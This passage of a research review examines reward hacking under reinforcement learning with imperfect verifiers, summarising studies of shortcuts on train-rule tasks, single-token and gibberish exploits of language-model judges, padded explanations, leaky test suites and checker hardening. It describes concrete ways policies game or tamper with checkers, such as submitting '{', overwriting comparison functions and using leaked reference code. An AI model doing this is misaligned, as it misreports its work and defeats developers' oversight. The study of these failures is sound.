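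Whether any of this is gaming depends on what the developer wants. Suppose that deriving an answer and recalling one raise the measure equally, so y = (1, 1). If the developer wants right answers from any source, d = (1, 1) and the squared cosine between y and d is 1. If the developer is training the policy to reason about problems nobody has solved, only derivation has value, so d = (1, 0) and the squared cosine falls to ½, even though the checker is the same. The second case is more typical, because mathematics problems with known answers are mostly training exercises.

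### Two trains and a missing rule

Some problems have too many acceptable answers to store, so the checker has to test the submitted answer by using it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks of this kind. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that separates the two groups. The same rule can take many forms, so the checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks whether it labels them correctly.

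The smallest example has two trains. Train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A model can solve the problem by answering that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. It can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". Both answers label both trains correctly, so both earn the reward. The second answer is a list of labels, like the leap-year lookup table. It breaks the task's written instruction to give a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, but the checker doesn't enforce that instruction.

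The researchers detect the list by renaming train0 to t1 and train1 to t2. They also rename the cars but leave the colours unchanged, then apply the same answer again. The rule still labels t1 eastbound because t1 still has a red car, but the list fails because it contains nothing about t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on closed models whose reasoning is hidden.

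Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at 1,000 tasks, spread over 20 levels of difficulty.

| Model | Solved with a real rule, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
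| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Across all the models, they report 40 shortcuts in the first ten levels and 458 in the next ten. (The counts by model add up to 41 and 459.) Baker's theory would predict this increase, since a list saves more work when the rule is harder to find. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect its behavior.

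Reasoning effort had a similar effect. By the researchers' count, GPT-5 mini took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. They suggest that models may use the extra computation to look for ways around the checker. But the number of tasks GPT-5 mini solved with a real rule also rose between low and high effort, from about 550 to about 800, so the extra effort produced roughly three more real solutions for every shortcut.

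Some of the lists were harder to spot. On one task, GPT-5 phrased its list as a rule, under which a train is eastbound if it contains one particular car, or another, and so on through the cars of the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign that training may push models to conceal the shortcut. The evidence for concealment is thin, because the task demanded a rule, and a model without a real one could produce this answer just by putting its list into the required form.

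None of the eight models that the researchers class as trained without RLVR took any shortcuts. This suggests that RLVR causes the shortcuts, but doesn't prove it. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3, took 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks, each for about 500 steps with the same settings, rewarding one on the original trains and the other on the renamed ones. They recorded both scores for both copies, on a scale up to 10. For the copy rewarded on the original trains, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. For the other copy,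 the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed, so the missing requirement is the natural explanation, although the size of the gap is uncertain with one run of each kind.

All of these results concern trains, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to other kinds of reasoning. They probably don't apply to problems with a single numerical answer, because there is nothing to list. The risk is greater when a problem asks for a formula or a construction and the checker tries the answer on a few cases.

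### When a language model does the comparing

Some checkers reject correct answers, which gives developers a reason to use a language model instead, since it can accept "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two kinds of checker in training. The choice made little difference for numerical competition answers, but a strong model-based checker became important when the answers were harder to verify.

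The drawback is that language models accept more wrong answers. In the MATH-500 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model-based checker accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and still refused 16.2 per cent of right ones, while the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers. But another model-based checker in the survey accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers and refused 39 per cent of right ones.

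Huang and colleagues combined rules with a language model, which checked only the answers the rules rejected. With a small general-purpose model, the policy's average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 under the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers, it accepted more of the correct ones, and a smaller share of those it accepted were wrong, but it was worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o graded fewer and fewer of the same outputs as correct. The policy had learned to earn reward by submitting a single "{" or a long run of gibberish.

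The clearest case of satisfying an answer checker without solving the problem is a judging model that accepts an empty answer, and this is unlikely to be a rare defect. The researchers tried 13 kinds of empty or deceptive answer on a range of judging models, and one small mathematical model accepted 78 per cent of the answers that only announced an explanation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that similar strings fooled GPT-4o and Claude 4. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs in a training run from that work became the words "Thought Process:".

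Checkers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much better at resisting deceptive answers. One of these, xVerify, accepted almost none, and when Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of it, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. They suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to mislead because a deceptive answer can influence that reasoning.

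In Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, an agent carries out errands on a simulated phone. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares fixed details exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to compare free text. In search tasks, it checks only the message that gives the user the answer. When the researchers used this checker as a reward, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code-like text. One message should have named the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events, but it contained a long series of nested conditions about counting attendees and named nobody. The judging model passed it.

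The trick resembles answering "37 × 43", except that here even the calculation was nonsense. The researchers think the text overwhelmed the judge. They added a general check on the style of the message, which stopped the exploit. On 450 human-labelled runs, 99 per cent of the runs their checker accepted were right, compared with 53 per cent for a language model judging alone. But those runs came from trying various models on the benchmark, which is a much easier test for a checker than a policy in training.

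### Looking for the holes before training

In the Gaia2 case, the agent found the flaw in the checker before the developers did. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes that developers search for such flaws themselves by fuzzing the checker. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs and records which ones cause problems. Ray's version gives each generated answer to both the checker under test and a stricter one. Answers that only the stricter checker rejects are candidates for exploits.

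To try the method, Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, for tool calls (the structured commands that agents send to other software) and for short programs. The faulty arithmetic checker took the first number anywhere in the output and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83 per cent). Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. A simple search with access only to the reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. But the search chose from a ready-made pool of templates, so a policy that has to invent its own exploits may need far longer.

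Ray also fuzzed existing checkers. Math-verify accepted all ten answers in which the right number appeared in the prose without a marked final answer. That counts as a fault only under Ray's stricter rules, since a reader might well accept some of those answers. A second checker, built on the algebra program SymPy, rejected all ten. Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the SymPy checker could read fewer formats. That limitation made no difference in this test, since both checkers accepted all 40 right answers. But 40 answers to simple arithmetic problems are unlikely to include the unusual formats that a strict checker would wrongly reject.

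Fuzzing finds bad answers that a checker accepts, but a policy can exploit only those it writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) accounts for both by defining a trick's exposure as the rate at which the untrained policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the checker accepts it. With 256 outputs per training step, a trick that makes up 1 per cent of outputs and that the checker accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step.

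Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven different models as judges. A trick took hold in 12 of the runs. The first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. This may explain why Huang and colleagues saw the policy exploit their fine-tuned judge but not the original model. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers.

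Tricks became common only on hard problems. A trick that passes the checker on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

The researchers' original policy produced any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so they had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning it on examples containing them. In three runs without planted examples, no trick took hold in 300 steps. The results are therefore good evidence about which hole a policy finds first, but weaker evidence about how often it finds one unaided.

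### When the reasons count too

A developer who wants sound reasoning needs a way to score it, and no exact score exists for mathematics. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a different task, where reasoning can be scored exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the sender's role. These have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features the decision depended on. An explanation gets the highest true score if it cites those features and no others.

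The researchers built seven kinds of faulty checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each, while recording the true score. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features can't lower that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. If three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites only those three has a true score of 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers the true score to about 0.55, but this checker gives both explanations the same score. By the end of training, the checker's score on unseen cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

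The researchers call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic checker gives high scores to poor explanations that the model can easily learn to produce, whereas a pessimistic one mostly underrates good explanations. One of the seven checkers was a language model, and it did no measurable harm in its single run. It was slightly pessimistic on the training cases and ranked most explanations correctly.

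In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the padding checker always lowered the true score, and in seven of them the drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none of them worked.

The faulty checker most like an answer checker rewarded the right decision and ignored the reasons. When two explanations differed in quality, it ranked them wrongly 50.4 per cent of the time (counting each tie as half an error), which is no better than chance. This result limits the paper's remark that checkers in mathematics are exact, because a checker can be exact about answers and still give no information about the working.

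The model didn't learn to pad with this checker. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision and earned the full reward, so the candidates in a group usually received equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 training steps didn't change the model. The few remaining updates were enough to do harm in at least one case. In a repeat with different software, the model finished 0.094 points below one trained on the exact score, even though its reward was almost perfect. The model that had learned to pad fell short by about the same amount.

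## Does training on a leaky checker teach the policy to game it?

Both of those faulty checkers made the model's explanations worse, but the model learned a trick from only one. A leaky test suite, which accepts some wrong programs, could likewise do harm whether or not it teaches the policy to exploit it. Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any checker with gaps must distort what the policy does. Zhang ran a preregistered experiment on this question, fixing the main measurements and thresholds in advance, and found almost no harm.

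### An argument that distortion is unavoidable

Wang and Huang's proof adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks. It assumes that an output's quality has N dimensions, such as correctness on ordinary inputs, handling of edge cases and readability, and that the checker covers only K of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each.

The developer values dimension i with weight wᵢ, and the checker rewards each dimension it covers with weight rᵢ. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the policy's behaviour that follows the reward, while the rest follows what the developer wants. The policy therefore acts as if its weights were

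λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. In the ideal division of effort, moving a little effort from one dimension to another gains nothing. One more unit of effort, weighted by wᵢ, is therefore worth the same everywhere.
2. The policy equalises the same quantities, but with its own weights.
3. Dividing the policy's weight by the developer's gives 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension. For a measured one it gives 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ, which is larger because rᵢ is positive.
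4. Suppose an unmeasured dimension still received more effort than in the ideal division. Its weight has shrunk the most, so every other dimension would have to receive more too, and the total would exceed the budget.

Unmeasured dimensions therefore get less effort than they should, and the developer gets less value. The theorem doesn't give the size of this loss. Suppose core behaviour and edge cases are equally valuable, but the checker covers only core behaviour, with a weight of 1. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the share of the best possible value that the policy delivers equals Baker's index, the cosine of the angle between the checker's weights and the developer's.

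| λ | Effort spent on edge cases | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |

Every row after the first shows distortion, but few developers would notice it in the second.

Wang and Huang also prove a theorem about agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and each pair of interacting tools adds another, so the number of dimensions, N, grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions the checker covers falls towards zero as tools are added. For example, five checks per tool could cover 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools.

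They conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as developers add tools, but this doesn't follow. It depends on distortion rising whenever coverage falls, which their first theorem doesn't show. In their own model, extra coverage can reduce value. With three equally valuable dimensions, square-root production and λ at ½, a checker that covers one dimension with a weight of 1 achieves 94 per cent of the possible value. If it also covers a second dimension with a weight of 9, this drops to 73 per cent.

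They also count a single overall score as one measured dimension, however much goes into it. That seems wrong for RLVR, where the reward is always a single number. A test that runs a whole program on an input responds to every interaction between the program's parts that affects the result. Such a test may still miss a great deal, but not because it returns only one score.

### What "inevitable" means

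A fixed budget is a reasonable assumption for a single output, but training changes what a policy can do with that budget. A policy that becomes a better programmer may handle edge cases better even though no test rewards it. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the trained policy with an ideal one, not with the same policy before training.

The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does nothing for the others. That is rarely true of code, and Budde used a version of Baker's model to show how much such links can change the result. Wang and Huang accept that these links weaken the distortion, but they maintain that some distortion will remain unless doing the measured work also gets all the unmeasured work done.

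The assumption that λ is above zero is hard to dispute, since a policy that ignored the reward could not learn from it. The size of λ is less certain, and Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. A pass/fail reward may also influence the policy less than their smooth reward does, because it gives no extra reward once a program passes.

The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that every dimension has some value to the developer. Special-casing and tampering have none, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It predicts that the policy will neglect useful work, whereas "reward hacking" usually suggests tricks. The paper discusses agents that degrade their own evaluation only in conjectures, which it keeps separate from the theorems. The assumptions therefore guarantee only some shortfall in unmeasured work compared with an ideal policy.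 That shortfall may be tiny and need not grow during training, and the policy may never discover a trick.

Another impossibility result has a similar limit. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem that when policies can vary continuously, as neural networks' policies do, the only useful unhackable proxy is one equivalent to the true reward. Other unhackable proxies generally exist if the developer considers only a finite set of policies. For a real test suite, then, some change of policy would almost certainly raise the score while lowering the true reward, but training may never make that change.

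### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Zhang trained pairs of identical models, changing only the tests that decided the reward. One model in each pair used the original MBPP tests, and the other used the many more that EvalPlus adds. Both trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight outputs and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhang ran five pairs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters.

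Zhang also used the extra tests to score both groups of models on 292 tasks they had not trained on. The models trained on the larger test set scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95 per cent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point gap that Zhang had set in advance as the most that would count as harmless. During training, the models on the leaky tests had collected 8.37 points more reward, so nearly all of that extra reward was inflation.

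The 1.5-point margin was generous, however, because training improved both models by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain, and even the upper bound of 0.75 points is more than a third of it.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 outputs from the main model that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6 per cent were really wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. The interval around that 47.6 per cent is wide, from 36 to 61 per cent, because the cases cluster in a few tasks. The figure was 69 per cent at first and fell as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a failure. For the other two models, the share of outputs that were really wrong was 45 and 63 per cent.

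A small audit before training predicted where these false positives would appear. Zhang had each untrained model write 16 programs per task, then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded outputs that were false positives during training. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9 per cent of rewarded outputs were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest.

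This success suggests that the errors were there from the start. Training on a leaky suite could produce false positives in two ways. The policy might learn to exploit the holes, in which case false positives should become more common. Or the suite might just go on accepting mistakes that the policy already made, which Zhang calls selection. The evidence favours selection:

- False positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, and the trend was indistinguishable from zero.
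- Zhang looked at 11 persistent errors in the trained models' output. Among untrained models' programs that slipped through the same holes, 9 of the 11 were at least as common.
- The largest hole let through 55 wrong programs, all different. A policy that had settled on a trick would presumably have repeated itself.

The policies did have a chance to learn to game the checker. In about one in eight of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only false positives.

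These results cover very small models and beginners' exercises. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps for two models and still found no growth, although the test on one of them would probably have missed a rise of about four points. The average may also hide some local harm. On held-out tasks with leaky tests of their own, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the leaky suite, but one of the other models did 1.4 points better, so the drop could easily be chance.

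### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Several researchers have concluded that RLVR tolerates a bad checker, mostly from tests with random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the test results for a whole group of outputs with a fixed probability, drawing again each time the policy attempted the problem. In the leap-year example, a reversal would turn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 into 0, 0, 0 and 1, and advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 into −0.58 and +1.73. If the probability is one in five, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its correct value, so the average update is smaller but still points the right way. If the probability is one in two, the average is zero.

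When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on MBPP with results reversed for whole groups of outputs, its held-out score stayed within 1 point of the error-free result at error rates up to 20 per cent and within about 2 points at 30 per cent, then fell sharply from 40 per cent. With so few runs, the true loss at 20 per cent could be nearly 3 points. Reversing the results of single outputs seemed to do more damage. At a 10 per cent error rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors.

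Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a general theory of random errors. It depends on one number, Youden's index:

J = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Under GRPO, the average advantage of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, where J is the share of right outputs the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Right outputs gradually take over if J is positive, and wrong ones do if it is negative. A checker that accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, so training should be slower than with a perfect checker but reach the same result.

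Their programming experiments reproduced the change of direction at J = 0. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, so errors can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' models scored 20.8 without errors, but at J = 0.3 they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Another study in the survey reversed the rewards on 30 per cent of questions, which gives a J of 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under this setup instead of learning slowly.

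When the suite is missing a test, J changes during training. Suppose that on the leap-year task a policy writes the full rule 20 per cent of the time, the lookup table 8 per cent and failing programs 72 per cent. The suite accepts every lookup table and no failing program, so it accepts a tenth of the wrong outputs and J is 0.9, which looks excellent. Once training has removed the failing programs, every wrong program left is a lookup table that the suite accepts, so J is zero. Longer training can't help then, because right and wrong programs earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that when several right solutions compete on equal terms, the one that was most common at the start tends to win. By the same reasoning, the full rule should beat the lookup table here, but it would lose on a task where the policy began by writing lookup tables more often.

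Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where they trained models on long decimal sums and built particular faults into a perfect checker. Random errors and a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, progress stopped well short of what models achieved with a perfect checker. By about step 50, the faulty checker accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave.

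Gupta and Joshi also tried checkers that accepted any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly went on to do the sum properly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

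Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using two measurements taken before training: how often the model produces the rewarded pattern, and whether outputs containing it tend to be better or worse than average. A pattern found in worse outputs leads to collapse if it is common and tends to die out if it is rare. Patterns found in better outputs spread, but the worst effect is usually that progress stops early.

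A lower overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee better training. The researchers halved the range of answers that the tolerant checker accepted by allowing errors on one side only. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse models, probably because it taught them to guess consistently high or low.

Ordinary checkers fall between these artificial cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that errors cluster within groups of outputs for the same problem, though some of this clustering may only reflect the problem's difficulty. The paper suggests that these clusters mostly give every output in a group the same verdict, in which case the group produces no update.

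### Scores that rise under random rewards

Models can improve even when the reward contains no information, so the 2 points that Zhang's models gained may not be due to the tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

The study's own explanation was that clipping, which limits how far each update can change an output's probability, might favour habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model's earlier training data contained test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest more than half the time, whereas Llama did so about 4 per cent of the time. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues,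 2025) disputes both explanations. Chen, Li and colleagues found gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that clipping is too weak to teach anything by itself. They argue that random rewards harm strong models less because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorised. They took two versions of an OLMo model, saved shortly before and after its developers began adding curated, task-focused data, and trained both on the same outputs with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the outputs, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Because the outputs were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. The researchers think the later version had abilities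 it wasn't yet using, and that almost any training on mathematics could bring them out.

Results varied widely between runs. When the earlier version had written the outputs, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, but in its best run it rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent. A large gain in a single run with random rewards may therefore be due to chance.

Zhang's comparison is still valid even if random rewards can improve a model, because both models in a pair would share any gain that doesn't depend on the reward. But the small gap between them is less reassuring. If most of the 2 points would have come from any reward, the choice of tests had little chance to make a difference. A third model trained on random rewards would have helped to settle this, and Gupta and Joshi recommend including one as standard.

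### One mistake or one trick for every problem

Some leaky checkers do teach a policy to cheat. In Countdown-Code, cheating went from very rare to almost universal. In Helff and colleagues' training experiment, only the model trained with the weaker checker learned to list the trains. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on how many problems accept the same wrong answer.

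They tested this on a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. It learned 64 multiplications, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each one, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme, each problem had its own wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 shared the same one. The checker's error rate was the same in both cases.

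| | Wrong answers as a share of rewarded ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44% |
| After training, separate wrong answers | 2.5% | 97% |
| After training, one shared wrong answer | 16.0% | 84% |

This happens because one set of parameters produces all the answers, so making an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises its probability, and each problem that rejects it lowers that probability. If only one problem accepts the answer, the other 63 lower its probability. In the simplest version of the theory, training amplifies a trick if it works on a larger share of problems than the policy currently passes. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the answer no longer mattered.

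The difference between shared and separate answers was more reliable than the direction of the change. With the shared answer, the ten runs ended between 2 and 56 per cent wrong, with a median slightly below the starting level. When the learning rate was tripled, all ten runs amplified the shared answer, by 60 points on average. At the highest rates, training amplified even the separate answers. Li and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis about larger models, but it fits the evidence well. A missing MBPP test usually lets through a bug specific to one task, whereas tampering can work on every task.

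Gaming also depends on whether the policy ever tries a cheat. In Rad and colleagues' model, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero however long training continues. Earlier exposure to cheating can supply the first examples, as the imitated solutions did in Countdown-Code. Generating more outputs per problem also gives the policy more chances to find a trick by accident.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured some of these effects in 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half the outputs were hacks. Training reached that step earlier with more outputs per problem, and also when moving from easy problems to hard ones. A better order for the same problems nearly doubled the time to reach it. The rate of hacking before training predicted this time poorly, since some models that hacked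 more at the start took longer to reach the threshold. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so small size alone can't explain why Zhang found no learned exploitation.

Hard problems may encourage hacking partly because honest solutions to them rarely earn rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite their own checker. Their first attempts to cheat failed and they went back to trying to solve the problems, but they later returned to cheating, most readily when honest solutions rarely passed. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of its outputs and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

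For larger agents, access to shortcuts may matter more than model size. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early training run in which agents found reference code that the developers had left accessible. They used it in 12.3 per cent of all attempts in one coding environment, and in 42.8 per cent of those that earned a reward. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) isolated the workspace of an agent with 35 billion parameters and restricted its tools. It reports confirmed hacking in 4 of 4,352 attempts, all on the same task. The two projects used different models, tasks and safeguards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of model size. Controlled experiments don't settle this either. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used any model larger than 32 billion parameters.

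## How can an incomplete checker be repaired?

Whether an incomplete checker does harm depends on which tricks it accepts and which ones the policy tries. Developers rarely know either before training, so repairing the checker is safer than leaving it as it is. Contract drafters have several remedies for a missing term, and machine-learning researchers have tried a counterpart to each. The most obvious remedy is to add the term, which for a test suite means adding a test.

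### Adding the missing tests

Rajan tried to automate this for eight hackable tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The loop worked like this:

1. A language model wrote tests that a known exploit should fail.
2. A program ran each new test on the reference solution. If the reference failed, the program discarded the test and the model tried again.
3. A second language model, the judge, read the surviving tests and decided whether they blocked the exploit.
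4. Rajan then ran every judged test on both the reference and the exploit, to see whether the judge was right.

Step 2 gave a clear result for 105 of the new tests, and 65 of those (61.9 per cent) failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct code. Rajan examined six faulty tests and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

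The judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In a version of the loop without step 2, it reported 7 of the 8 tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across four versions of the loop, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these, the test failed on the reference patch, an error that step 2 catches. In the other 16, the test passed on both the reference patch and the exploit, so it blocked nothing, and step 2 does not catch this.

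The test covered only eight tasks, and the model that wrote the unit tests, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025. Rajan also found a bug that had made most of the later runs target the wrong exploits, so we can learn little from comparing the versions. But the general approach does much better when repairs are checked without relying on a model's judgment. Rajan later counted a repair only if the reference solution passed the new test and the wrong patch failed it. By that standard, the loop produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data and for all 23 hacked tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2.

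Even a test that meets this standard may block one exploit and leave others open, or reject correct solutions that differ from the reference. Rajan ran the tests written for 12 wrong DeepSWE patches on all 437 passing patches for the same tasks. The tests rejected those 12 and 19 others. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so they could be wrong patches or correct ones rejected by mistake.

A developer can also look for missing terms without an attacker. For tasks with scientific results, Rajan took the reference output and corrupted it in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling the rows. Of 40 checkers, 5 accepted some clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations in the table were blank. An attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on each. Rajan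 fixed four of the checkers. The fifth accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and fixing it would require a specialist to decide how much error is tolerable, which testing can't determine.

Engineers' time costs more than machine time. Each version of Rajan's loop cost less than six dollars to run, while the engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro spent an average of about 33 minutes on each of the original tasks. Even after that work, Rajan could still hack nearly a quarter of the tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

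### Moving the checker out of reach

As the worked example on tampering showed, new tests do little good if the agent can disable the whole suite. The method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* therefore starts by separating the agent from the checker. A program runs the reference solution and records which files the solution changes. It then copies only those files into a separate sandbox for each later run, and the checker runs there.

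A loop then repairs the remaining flaws. One model, the hacker, reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task. Another, the fixer, changes the checker or shortens the list of files allowed into the sandbox. Each change must pass three controls: a review for weakened or hidden requirements, a replay of known honest solutions, and an attempt at the task by a model that hasn't seen the checker. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

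The researchers used a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair the checkers, then attacked the repaired checkers with stronger models. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Checker | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with a guide to published exploits | Attacks with the checker's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
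| Separated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated, then repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired but not separated | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separated, repaired without the three controls | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

In the fourth row, repairs without separation left most of the published exploits working, which is consistent with the tampering example. In the last row, repairs made without the controls reduced attacks further but also lowered the honest success rate by about 20 points. An attack rate means little without the honest success rate, because a checker that rejects everything also blocks every attack.

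One task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single repair is seldom enough. The hacker replaced a standard comparison function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the body of the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the fixer made another repair after each. Opus 5, which could read the code, then tried three times to game this checker and failed each time. It succeeded in all three attempts on a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a whole batch of attacks.

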